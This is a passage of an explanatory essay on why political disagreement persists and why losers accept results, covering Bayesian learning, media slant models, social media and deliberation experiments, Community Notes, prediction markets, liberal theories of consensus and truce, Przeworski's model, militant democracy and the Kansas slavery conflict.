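When both are 90 per cent sure, a longer list hardly helps. They could add thousands more countries and learn very precisely that 70 per cent of the historian's cases are peaceful, but they still would not know whether to trust her. When Daniel distrusts her, the same list makes the two disagree more, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

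The example adapts a case from *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006). They prove that if two people start with different beliefs and don't completely rule out any interpretation of the evidence, they will almost always still disagree after seeing an infinite amount of it. Some pairs will disagree more than they did at the start, and both people can know this in advance. The two people will agree only about what further evidence will look like. Ruth and Daniel, for instance, both expect 70 per cent of the historian's next batch to be peaceful.

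Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that a small doubt about the evidence can leave a large disagreement. In any standard model where two people converge, a suitably chosen, vanishingly small doubt can make each nearly certain both of learning the truth and of ending up far from the other. Whether a given small doubt has this effect depends on how likely people consider results far from their expectations. Agreement survives if they consider such results astronomically unlikely, as under a bell curve, but can fail if they consider them merely rare.

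Their example of a surprise is a university president who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. If a candidate has three articles there, she favours promotion, and five make her keener. If the candidate had two thousand, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. A voter who hears the same accusation against a politician every day for a year may likewise start to doubt the newspapers. More encouragingly, Acemoglu and his co-authors also show that when the doubt is small, opinions can stay close together for a long time before they separate. Real debates end, so this may matter more in practice than the result about infinite evidence.

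The political scientist John Bullock concludes that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. He is right that failing to converge doesn't prove anyone irrational. But Bayesian reasoning is therefore a weak standard of rationality, because someone who distrusts a source enough can justify almost any response to its evidence.

Henry's claim is about facts. If Ruth wants an official church because the nation owes God public worship, the historian's list gives her no reason to change her mind, unless she also believes that God rewards such nations with peace.

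### Large majorities and right answers

The Marquis de Condorcet, who described the voting cycle, also gave a reason to trust majorities. Suppose three voters each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters it is right about 98 per cent of the time, and the probability approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

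Independence is a demanding condition, because voters who never speak to each other may still read the same misleading report and then tend to be wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a way to repair the theorem by looking at how people vote given all the influences they share. But some of those influences will be misleading, and in those cases the average voter may do worse than a coin toss. Open discussion gives voters more influences in common, though it usually also improves their individual judgement by giving them more information.

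The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer independent of the vote. To say that a voter is right 60 per cent of the time is to compare her votes with answers that were already correct before she voted. If the majority were right by definition, as in the strangest reading of Holmes, the theorem would be trivial.

A jury deciding whether a man fired a gun meets this condition, but a legislature deciding whether to establish a church may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the theorem doesn't require moral truths to exist independently of human beings, because a standard that a society constructed before the vote would be enough. This helps where people already share such a standard, but the two sides in a conflict of values usually disagree about what it is. And if there is a moral truth but most voters grew up with the same mistake about it, adding more of them makes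 the wrong result more likely. In the American South in 1830, for example, a vote among white voters would very reliably have produced a majority for slavery.

### Newspapers that slant towards their readers

Ruth and Daniel at least see the same list, but most people learn about politics from sources that compete for their attention. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) ask how competition affects accuracy if readers like to see their beliefs confirmed.

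Their newspapers never lie, but they can leave things out. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent. One paper reports that 200,000 more people are out of work, quotes a gloomy economist and doesn't mention the earlier rate. Another reports a rise of "just 0.2 percent", quotes an optimist and doesn't mention the level. Readers pay for news but dislike two things about it: heavy slant, because it wastes their time, and distance from what they already believe. In symbols, a reader with belief *b* gets

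*U* = *u* − χ*s*² − φ(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

where *u* is the basic value of news, *s* is the slant, *n* is the news as printed, *P* is the price, and χ and φ measure how much the reader dislikes slant and unwelcome news.

If readers want only the truth (φ = 0), neither a monopoly nor two competing papers will slant the news. If all readers share the same bias, two competing papers will slant towards it as much as a monopoly would, and competition only lowers prices. So if everyone in a country distrusts the same foreign power, the country can have many newspapers without any of them reporting accurately on that power.

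When readers disagree, competition makes slant worse. Suppose that readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and that they dislike slant and unwelcome news equally. To keep every reader, a single newspaper slants towards 0, the middle of that range. Two competing newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, which are beyond even the most extreme readers' beliefs. If the facts are at 0.4, the single newspaper reports 0.2, while the competitors report −0.55 and 0.95. The competitors move so far apart because a newspaper that resembles its rival has to compete on price, while one that is very different can charge more. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore warn that a new moderate station in a divided region might push existing stations to become more extreme.

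In the same model, a reader who buys both newspapers can get all the facts, because each prints the ones the other leaves out. She couldn't do this if both papers leaned the same way. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that accuracy depends more on having readers who disagree than on competition as such. This is an argument for open debate, but in this model open debate helps only people who also read their opponents.

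Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) offer a rival explanation with a more hopeful result. In their model, readers want the truth but can't tell which newspapers are good, so they trust a newspaper more when its reports match what they already believed. Newspapers therefore slant the news to look reliable. Competition between independent owners can reduce this bias, and so can independent evidence about what happened. An election result, for example, exposes a newspaper that predicted it wrongly. Conflicts of value lack this check, because no comparable event will reveal whether a nation owes God public worship.

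Even on purely factual questions, more speakers don't always provide more information. In a 2017 result described in The Conversation, Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica found that competition brings out more information if each speaker can make the audience better informed without anybody else's help. Otherwise, it can fail. For example, two drug companies that know how well their products work may both stay vague if some customers would buy a drug that only partly works, even though both companies and all the patients would gain if both disclosed more.

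### Following the other side

People may become polarized because they hear only their own side. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested whether exposure to the other side reduces polarization on Twitter. In October 2017 they surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group 11 dollars to follow an automated account for a month. Participants weren't told when they agreed that the account would repost 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and campaigners on the other side. The researchers used weekly quizzes to check whether participants were reading the messages.

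The main analysis covered 697 Democrats and 542 Republicans. Bail and colleagues measured policy positions by asking participants how much they agreed with ten statements, on a seven-point scale. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative. Democrats who received it became 0.02 points more liberal, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

The larger figure many people remember from this study is a shift of 0.60 points among the 53 Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. That estimate comes from attributing the whole effect to them, so it isn't separate evidence of a stronger reaction. Bail and colleagues couldn't say why Republicans had moved. The cause may have been seeing more political messages, whatever their source, or irritation with the prominent people whose messages filled the feed. Participants saw messages from opponents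 but didn't talk with them, and the survey scale didn't measure hostility or knowledge of facts.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla got a different result when they studied television. In September 2020 they paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. These viewers became about 5 percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to believe that people could suffer from long Covid, and about 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their factual beliefs and some of their policy positions moved towards the other side, though much of the change faded once the payments stopped. Together the two experiments suggest that exposure can either moderate opinions or harden them, depending on what people see. News reports contain many facts that are new to the viewer, while messages from rival politicians may mostly remind people why they dislike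 them.

### Changing the feed

For the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Its own researchers took part but couldn't block publication. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one experiment, with 23,377 consenting Facebook users. From late September to late December, the researchers reduced how much the treated users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36 per cent of what the treated users saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group.

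Nyhan and colleagues registered eight measures in advance, including belief in false claims, ideological extremity and affective polarization. None changed measurably, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them.

This conflicts less with Bail and colleagues' finding than it may seem. Their cautious estimate for Republicans was 0.11 standard deviations, just small enough for the Facebook experiment to have missed. The treated users also didn't see much more from their opponents, because most of the replacement posts came from sources that leaned neither way. Political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw in the months before the experiment. The result is strong evidence against the idea that like-minded feeds were driving people apart during the experiment, but we can learn much less from it about the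 effects of arguing with people who disagree.

Another experiment in the series, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), replaced the algorithmic feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with posts in reverse chronological order. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, neither this change nor removing reshared posts altered political attitudes. But users who no longer saw reshared posts knew less about the news, probably because they had been getting much of it from those posts.

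Critics pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feeds used for comparison in the chronological experiment contained less misinformation than usual. All these experiments also changed participants' feeds but not their friends, politicians or television channels. Giving a few thousand people different feeds won't reveal whether algorithms change how politicians behave.

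Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered participants' feeds without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 people, and showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on the 100-point thermometer among those who saw fewer and cooled by about two points among those who saw more, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

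Two points is a small change, but it took only ten days. The experiment changed how much hostility people saw, not how often they met opposing opinions, which may explain why it affected their own hostility when the Facebook experiment didn't. The method requires someone to decide which posts count as antidemocratic. It might lower the ranking of posts by a supporter of an official church who sincerely believes that God's law should override a popular vote.

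A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya reports almost the opposite. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their hostility towards the other party didn't change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. This is a serious problem for studies that only switch an algorithm off, including those at Meta, because it may already have changed users' views by then.

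### A weekend in one room

Reading an opponent's posts is a limited form of debate. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has spent decades organising a fuller form, which he calls a deliberative poll. He surveys a random sample of the public, gives them balanced briefing material, and has them discuss it in small groups with trained moderators. The participants also question experts from both sides, then retake the survey.

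In September 2019, Fishkin, Larry Diamond and their colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for "America in One Room", a long weekend of discussion about immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. For comparison, more than 800 people who stayed at home answered the same questions as the participants.

Some policy positions changed a lot. The share of the Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to come legally fell from 79 per cent before the weekend to 40 per cent after it. Among the Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings account fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Each party's feelings towards the other warmed by about 13 points on the thermometer, several times the change from ten days of reordered feeds.

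In 2021 Fishkin's team held a similar event online, where over 900 people discussed climate and energy. Participants in both parties moved towards stronger action on most proposals. At another event in 2023, on reforming American democracy, Republican support for letting people with criminal convictions vote after their release rose from about a third to well over half. So the first result didn't depend on one particular weekend or on meeting in person. Fishkin and colleagues also found that participants in the 2019 event still voted differently from the comparison group a year later, a difference the researchers attribute to a greater interest in politics.

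It is hard to tell which part of the weekend produced the results, because it combined moderators, briefing papers, experts and shared meals. Everyone who attended was also willing to spend several days talking politics with strangers. People who think discussion with the other side is pointless or sinful would mostly have stayed away.

The changes in policy may also owe more to facts than to values. A Republican may drop a proposal he had thought practical when he learns how long legal immigration takes, and a Democrat may do the same when she learns what the savings accounts would cost, without either reconsidering what makes a society good. Christian List, Fishkin and others reported in 2013 that deliberative polls tend to bring people's rankings closer to the single-peaked pattern that prevents voting cycles. But they found a greater effect on less prominent issues, and conflicts between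 value systems are usually among the most prominent.

Even so, talking can reduce hostility in long-divided places. In 2007 Fishkin and colleagues ran a deliberative poll on education with more than a hundred parents in Omagh, Northern Ireland. Catholics and Protestants there mostly attend separate schools, and a bomb had killed 29 people in the town nine years earlier. After the poll, participants were more inclined to see the other community as trustworthy and open to reason. This change did not require them to give up any religious conviction or agree about which state Northern Ireland should belong to.

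### Notes that opponents both find helpful

Weekends with moderators are expensive, and most public argument happens online. Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) began testing in 2021 as Birdwatch, changes the rules of online debate. Volunteers write short notes under posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

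The system doesn't ask for anyone's politics. It compares past ratings and places volunteers who tend to rate notes alike near each other on a scale. It then fits this formula to the rating that each volunteer gives each note:

rating = *m* + *a* + *h* + *f* × *g*

Here *m* is the average rating of all notes, *a* is how generously the volunteer rates, *f* is the volunteer's position on the scale, and *g* is how strongly the note appeals to one end of it. The remaining term, *h*, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the volunteers' leanings. X publishes notes with a high enough *h*.

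Suppose 90 volunteers from one camp and 10 from the other rate two notes. All 90 find note A helpful and none of the 10 do, so it has 90 per cent approval. Note B has 70 per cent approval in each camp. A would win a simple vote, but the formula attributes much of its popularity to the raters' leanings. A simplified version that gives both camps equal weight scores A at 50 per cent and B at 70. This is closer to Lijphart's mutual veto than to majority rule, since a large camp can't publish a note over the other's objections.

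The published notes seem to be good. Medical researchers checked 205 notes about Covid vaccines and judged about 97 per cent entirely accurate. In a survey experiment with 1,810 Americans, Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found that people on both left and right trusted such notes more than a bare warning label, mainly because the notes explain what is wrong. The notes also helped them recognise misleading posts. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that after X attaches a note, a post gets about 46 per cent fewer reposts than it otherwise would.

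But most of a post's audience has usually seen it by then. The same study estimated that notes reduced reposts by only about 12 per cent over a post's whole life. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts when Twitter first rolled the system out, and also blamed the delay. Many notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 election and found that for 74 per cent of them, X had not shown users an accurate note that volunteers had written. Opponents are least likely to approve the same note when a claim is highly divisive, so requiring their agreement makes notes trustworthy but also keeps them off some of the posts that most need them.

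The system also selects for agreement rather than truth. If both camps share a mistake, as the readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model do when they all distrust the same country, a note that corrects it will probably fail. The scale measures whichever division explains most of the ratings, which in the United States is largely left against right, so it could miss a smaller dispute between two churches.

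Community Notes deals with factual beliefs. Only one side would approve a note disputing a bishop's claim about God. Even for factual beliefs, the studies of reposts show only that fewer people passed the post on, not whether anyone changed a belief.

### Betting on disputed claims

In *Why the marketplace of ideas needs more markets* (2025), the philosopher Bartek Chomanski argues that fact-checks, labels and removals are ineffective and biased, and that platforms should replace professional fact-checkers with prediction markets run by their users.

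A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as one dollar, if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. If a contract on "crime rose in this town last year" costs 20 cents, the price implies that the claim is about 20 per cent likely to be true. Someone who thinks the real figure is 60 per cent expects to make 40 cents on each contract, and her buying pushes the price up. A platform could display the price beside posts that make the claim.

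Betting markets would solve one problem with the marketplace of ideas, which is that people usually lose nothing by holding false opinions. A reader can enjoy a flattering report about her party, but she loses money if she bets on it and it proves wrong. Anyone willing to bet can also help set the price, so no official or company chooses the answer in advance.

Somebody still has to decide who won the bet. In 2025, traders on the betting site Polymarket staked more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers that several news outlets called a suit. The holders of a digital token, whose votes settle disputes on the site, ruled that it wasn't one, and many losing traders were furious. People will certainly also dispute whether a policy "failed". With a market, someone rules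 on the facts at the end of the argument instead of the beginning. This is an improvement if the traders have agreed on a clear test beforehand, such as a figure from the national statistics office, and if they trust that office.

Betting also gives people with more money more influence over the price. A wealthy campaigner could buy contracts to make a false claim look likely. Other traders would have a reason to bet against her, but that reason might be too weak in a small market about a minor local story.

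No test could settle a bet on whether the nation owes God public worship. A market could take bets on whether most citizens will think so in twenty years, and its price might be quite accurate, but it would only forecast what people will believe.

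## Why losers accept a result, and when they stop

Traders who lost money on Zelensky's jacket could complain and close their accounts. People who lose a vote on an official church can stop obeying the government, which is more dangerous, but they usually don't. Political theorists' explanations for this differ most over what happens when one side becomes much stronger than the other.

Suppose Catholics and Protestants each make up about half of a country. The constitution lets everyone worship freely and gives neither church official status. Over two generations the Catholics grow to 70 per cent of the population, which is enough to change the constitution. Whether they change it depends on why they accepted it.

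### Truces and shared principles

They may have accepted it as two hostile states accept a treaty, a comparison from *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987). Each state keeps the treaty because it would lose more by breaking it, partly in reputation, but would still pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. Rawls calls such a truce a modus vivendi. His example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If the Catholics in the imagined country still believe this, they will end religious freedom once they have the votes.

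Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the common rules from within its own value system. In his model, some citizens belong to a religion that teaches that faith must be free. Others follow Kant or Mill and value autonomy or individuality. The rest have no complete philosophy but think the values of fair cooperation normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. None of these groups supports freedom of worship merely to keep the peace, so none has a reason to abandon it after growing stronger. Rawls's test of a real consensus is whether support for the rules would survive such a change in power. For example, Catholics who believe that God wants only freely given worship would still support the constitution if they became the majority.

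He also explains how a truce might turn into a consensus. Most people have never worked out whether their religion requires, permits or forbids equal liberty for other faiths. They may come to value free institutions because they bring peace and fairness. If somebody later points out that these institutions conflict with their doctrine, they may revise the doctrine.

The history of the Catholic Church fits this account quite well. Pope Pius IX condemned religious freedom as a general principle in 1864, but American Catholics lived under it for generations. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to it, in a document that the American Jesuit John Courtney Murray helped draft. American Catholics were a minority and had little to lose from religious freedom. Spain is a better test, because nearly everyone there was Catholic and Franco's government restricted Protestant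 worship. In 1967 that government passed a law on religious liberty. But truces don't always develop this way. In Lebanon, for example, the sects still bargain over how to divide the offices of state.

Rawls recognised that some people can't join the consensus, such as someone who believes that the salvation of a whole people is at stake and is worth a civil war. He thought liberals might have to deny that belief outright, and so assert part of the religious or philosophical doctrine they had hoped to leave out of politics.

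John Gray thought that Rawls asked for too much agreement. *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?* (Rossi 2017) explains that Gray finds two projects in the liberal tradition, a search for rational consensus on the best way of life and a search for terms of peace among many ways of life. Gray keeps only the second. In a passage quoted in a Hoover Institution review of his work, he asks for "common institutions in which the claims of rival values can be reconciled", and he doesn't think that people need common values to live under them. If he is right, the growth of the Catholic population will probably lead to new negotiations. The Catholics might ask for public holidays or money for their schools, and the Protestants would concede what they had to. Gray would see nothing disgraceful in changing the old terms, because they also depended on how strong each side was.

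Rossi points out that this is a problem for liberals, because if institutions only have to keep the peace between ways of life, liberal ones have no special claim to be the best. The Ottoman sultans, for instance, let Christian and Jewish communities run many of their own affairs for centuries, while giving them a lower status than Muslims. Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, objects that Gray also relies on a contested value, because members of a warrior class might rather dominate others or die fighting than live in peace. More ordinary groups disagree about what peaceful coexistence is. A Protestant marching band in a Catholic street in Belfast may think it is celebrating peacefully, while many residents see an invasion. Prospect's *what is a liberal society* also raises doubt about whether people will keep obeying the law if they share no moral understanding that supports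 it.

Gray describes better than Rawls how most settlements between enemies begin. But the Protestants in the imagined country need to know whether the settlement will protect them once they are weak, and Gray can't promise them that it will.

### Opponents who keep arguing

In *Justice Is Conflict* (1996), the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire looked for something that rivals share even when they agree on no principle of justice. He argues that ideas about fair shares and fair punishments will always vary with people's conceptions of the good. But almost every society needs courts, councils to discuss war and peace, and inquiries into disasters, and a fair decision in any of these requires hearing the other side. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, this applies even to dictators, who have to listen to their generals and admirals.

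A group that wants its way can dominate the others, or it can argue its case in an existing institution. The institution's detailed rules are accidents of history, but each side must get a hearing. Hampshire compares arguing under such rules to a duel, and domination to a pub brawl. Pushkin died in a duel and Marlowe in a brawl, and people have always felt that the two deaths were different, because a duel gives both men the same chance. People who argue in such institutions learn to expect a reply and prepare for it. Hampshire thinks they carry this habit into private thought, so that a person weighing a decision alone is imitating a public argument.

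Stuart Hampshire wanted procedures that were locally established and familiar, according to Philosophy Now's *Sir Stuart Hampshire*. This suggests that people may be more loyal to an old council of elders than to a parliament designed by foreign advisers, if the elders listen to both sides.

With this habit, the Catholics in the imagined country would hear the Protestants before changing the constitution, but they could still change it. A majority can listen to an argument and then ignore it, and Hampshire's principle includes no rule for what to do if people still disagree after everyone has spoken. Times Higher Education's *Just when you thought democratic socialism was buried* quotes his description of it as "a bond between persons, but not a very powerful bond".

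The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe also thinks conflict is permanent, but she emphasises passion more than fair hearings. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she distinguishes enemies, who want to destroy each other, from adversaries, who fight each other's ideas without questioning anyone's right to defend them. She calls the contest between adversaries "agonism" and thinks democratic institutions should turn enemies into adversaries. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean. Every settlement is a temporary victory for one interpretation, so the Catholics could govern as Catholics as long as the Protestants remained free to organise and replace them.

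Mouffe is unusual in worrying about too little conflict. She argues that if the main parties agree on nearly everything, voters who disagree with them may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. One of her examples is Austria, where the two largest parties had governed together for much of the postwar period. Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party won 27 per cent of the vote in 1999. His campaign against immigration may explain that result as much as the lack of a real opposition does.

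Her theory also sets a condition for entry, much like Rawls's. A Catholic who thinks that false religions have no rights is, in her terms, an enemy because he rejects equal liberty. She openly calls drawing this line a political decision.

### The loser's calculation

Adam Przeworski, a Polish-American political scientist, explained obedience without assuming that anyone believes in the rules. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), he describes democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. The losers accept defeat if they expect to do better by staying in the system than by trying to overthrow it. In a simple version, the value of staying is

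*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

where *p* is the chance of winning later, *W* is the value of winning and *L* is the value of losing again.

Suppose winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 2, because even the losers benefit from courts, roads and peace. If the losers have a 0.4 chance of winning later, staying is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2, or 5.2. If fighting is worth 4, after allowing for the risk of defeat and the damage of war, the losers stay. The table changes one number at a time.

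| Situation | Chance of winning later | Value of losing | Value of staying | Value of fighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary politics | 0.4 | 2 | 5.2 | 4 | They stay |
| Little hope of winning | 0.1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | They fight |
| Losing destroys what they hold sacred | 0.4 | −5 | 1 | 4 | They fight |

With ordinary stakes, losers will accept the result if their chance of winning later is above 25 per cent. With sacred stakes, they need a chance above 60 per cent. If both sides have sacred stakes, no election can satisfy them, because their chances of winning can't both be that high. They would have to take the question off the ballot, or something would have to make fighting less attractive.

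The last row assumes that fighting is still worth 4. This makes sense if a breakaway province could keep its shrine safe, or if believers think they have a duty to resist even when they are going to lose. If losing a war would also destroy the shrine, fighting would be worth less too, and the losers might stay after all. Putting every outcome on a single scale is another simplification. The settlers and refugees in the West Bank and Gaza surveys who rejected compromise whatever they were offered in return would presumably also refuse to count losing a holy place as a loss of 5 that enough victories elsewhere could balance.

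Przeworski's approach does fit a pattern that he and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997, that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975. Losers in rich countries have more to lose from a war, although rich countries also differ from poor ones in many other ways. Thailand, where the army seized power in 2006, is a later exception.

### What makes losers give up on the rules

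The table's second row shows the position of a permanent minority. But a group that expects to win the next election may also fight if the present loss is irreversible. If the government fells a sacred forest, the worshippers can't get the trees back by winning power later. Suppose this reduces the value of winning from 10 to 3. Even with the original 0.4 chance of winning, staying is then worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, which is less than the value of fighting.

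Divisions are more dangerous when they coincide. If the Protestants in the imagined country are also poorer, speak another language and live in one province, they may be a permanent minority on every issue. They also have a territory to defend and few friends on the other side, which makes fighting more practical. In 1847, a short civil war between Switzerland's Catholic and Protestant cantons killed about a hundred people. But language and religion divided the country along different lines, so French-speaking Catholics in Fribourg were allied with German-speaking Catholics in Lucerne on some questions and with French-speaking Protestants in Vaud on others. Political scientists often give this as one reason for the peace that followed, though the winners also treated the losers mildly.

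Losers also need to trust the people who count the votes and judge the complaints, because their chance of winning later depends on a fair count. After Kenya's presidential election in December 2007, the opposition leader Raila Odinga said his opponents had stolen it. He refused to go to court because he thought the judges favored the president. More than a thousand people died in the violence that followed. Kenya's 2010 constitution created a new Supreme Court. When Odinga lost again in 2013, he challenged the result there and accepted the court's ruling against him. In 2017 the same court annulled an election that he had lost.

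### Parties that would end the contest

All of this assumes that the winners will hold another election. A party that intends to abolish elections can use them to take power, so its opponents must decide whether to let it compete.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that unlimited tolerance leads to the end of tolerance, because the intolerant will destroy the tolerant if nobody resists them. He called this the "paradox of tolerance". He thought it would be most unwise to suppress intolerant doctrines while argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though people often quote the paradox as an argument for banning hateful opinions. But he claimed a right to use force because some movements forbid their followers to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with fists or pistols. His limit on tolerance is close to Hampshire's,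 since it depends on whether people will hear the other side.

Karl Loewenstein, a lawyer who had fled Nazi Germany, wanted democracies to act earlier. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937), he argued that fascism was mainly a technique for taking power and that it exploited the freedoms democracies gave it. He recommended laws against party militias, political uniforms and subversive parties. West Germany's 1949 constitution gave its Constitutional Court the power to ban parties. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communists in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party because, although the party wanted to abolish the democratic order, it had no realistic prospect of doing so.

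Banning a party reduces its chance of winning later to zero, so by Przeworski's calculation its supporters have much less reason to stay peaceful. In December 1991 the Islamic Salvation Front won the first round of Algeria's parliamentary election by a wide margin. Some of its leaders had said that democracy was incompatible with God's law. The army cancelled the second round in January, and the authorities banned the party in March. The civil war that followed killed at least 100,000 people, by most estimates. Nobody knows whether the Front would have held another election. The German bans were much less risky because the parties were small, but democracies also have the least need to ban small parties.

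Militant democracy protects democratic competition from people who would end it, which requires someone to judge their intentions before they can act on them. It is therefore not neutral between value systems, and Loewenstein did not claim that it was.

### Kansas votes on slavery

Events in Kansas in the 1850s combined almost all of these problems. In 1820 Congress had banned slavery in most of the western land north of latitude 36°30′. This truce between free and slave states, called the Missouri Compromise, kept the peace for more than thirty years. In 1854 Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois persuaded Congress to replace it in two new territories, Kansas and Nebraska, with what he called popular sovereignty. Settlers there would be "perfectly free to form and regulate their domestic institutions in their own way". Congress would neither impose slavery nor forbid it, so it seemed to favour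 neither side.

The Kansas-Nebraska Act did not say clearly who counted as a settler. Slavery's supporters in neighbouring Missouri and its opponents in New England both hurried to send people there. A census in early 1855 found 2,905 eligible voters in Kansas, but officials counted more than 6,300 votes in the March election for a legislature. Thousands of armed Missourians had crossed the border for the day. The legislature made it a crime to say or print that people had no right to own slaves in Kansas.

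The antislavery settlers refused to recognise this legislature. They wrote their own constitution at Topeka and elected their own governor, so the territory had two governments. The settlers also voted, by about three to one, to keep free black people out. President Franklin Pierce backed the official legislature. In May 1856 proslavery men attacked the antislavery town of Lawrence, and a few days later the abolitionist John Brown and his followers dragged five men from their homes and killed them. The historian Dale Watts attributes 56 deaths in the territory to the political conflict.

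More voting did not help, because each side controlled different ballots. A convention at Lecompton, whose election most antislavery settlers had boycotted, wrote a proslavery constitution in 1857. People could vote for the constitution "with slavery" or "without slavery", but not against the constitution as a whole, and even the version without slavery let owners keep the slaves they already had in Kansas. The antislavery side boycotted the vote, and the version with slavery won by 6,226 votes to 569. Two weeks later the territory's new antislavery legislature held its own referendum, and 10,226 people voted to reject the constitution. President James Buchanan still asked Congress to accept it. Douglas broke with him because he thought the Lecompton vote made a mockery of popular sovereignty. Kansans rejected the constitution again in August 1858, by about six to one.

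That autumn Douglas defended his Senate seat in seven debates with Abraham Lincoln. Douglas argued that each community should decide about slavery for itself, as it did about its other laws, and he had said that he didn't care how it voted. Lincoln replied that nobody who thought slavery was wrong could consistently say he didn't care whether people voted for it. In a speech at Peoria in 1854, he had also attacked the claim that popular sovereignty was self-government. He said that when a white man governed himself, that was self-government, but when he also governed another man, that was despotism. But Lincoln did not propose to abolish slavery in the southern states, and in the fourth debate he denied that he wanted social and political equality between black and white people.

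Michael Sandel uses the Lincoln–Douglas debates against Rawls in *Democracy's Discontent* (1996). Douglas's reason for setting aside the morality of slavery resembles the case for public reason. He thought Americans would never agree about it and that arguing over it threatened to break up the country. Sandel argues that nobody can decide whether to set a moral question aside without some view about the answer. If slavery is as evil as Lincoln thought, keeping the peace is not a good enough reason to leave it to local voters.

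Rawls could reply that his theory does not leave slavery to a vote, because equal basic liberties take it "off the political agenda" and no majority may introduce it. He says citizens can derive this from ideas already present in a democratic culture. Sandel answers that the idea of equal citizenship in American culture in Lincoln's time was arguably compatible with slavery. Citizens can appeal to a richer idea of equality today partly because Lincoln's side won the Civil War.

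Sandel is right about Douglas. Popular sovereignty let white men vote on whether black people could be enslaved, and gave black people no vote. A formally neutral ballot could not correct this, because the decision to hold such a vote was already partisan. But taking slavery off the agenda would have been partisan too, as slaveholders said. If Kansans had voted only on the route of a railway, the vote would have been less partisan, because nobody's freedom would have depended on it.

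Slaveholders' prospects were also getting worse nationally. Free and slave states had equal numbers of senators until California joined as a free state in 1850, and the North's population was growing faster. In 1860 Lincoln won the presidency with about 40 per cent of the popular vote and no electoral votes from the states that later seceded. To southern slaveholders, this looked like permanent defeat on the question that mattered most to them. Seven states left the Union before Lincoln took office. Kansas became a free state in January 1861, after several southern senators had left the Senate.

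The Missouri Compromise was a successful modus vivendi for most white Americans. But between 1820 and 1850, while it kept the peace, the number of enslaved people in the country rose from about 1.5 million to 3.2 million. Enslaved people took no part in the bargain, and the losers ignored them when deciding whether to accept it, because they had little power to fight. A stable settlement may therefore be very unjust to people whose consent isn't needed to maintain it.

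### If the strong stop needing the weak

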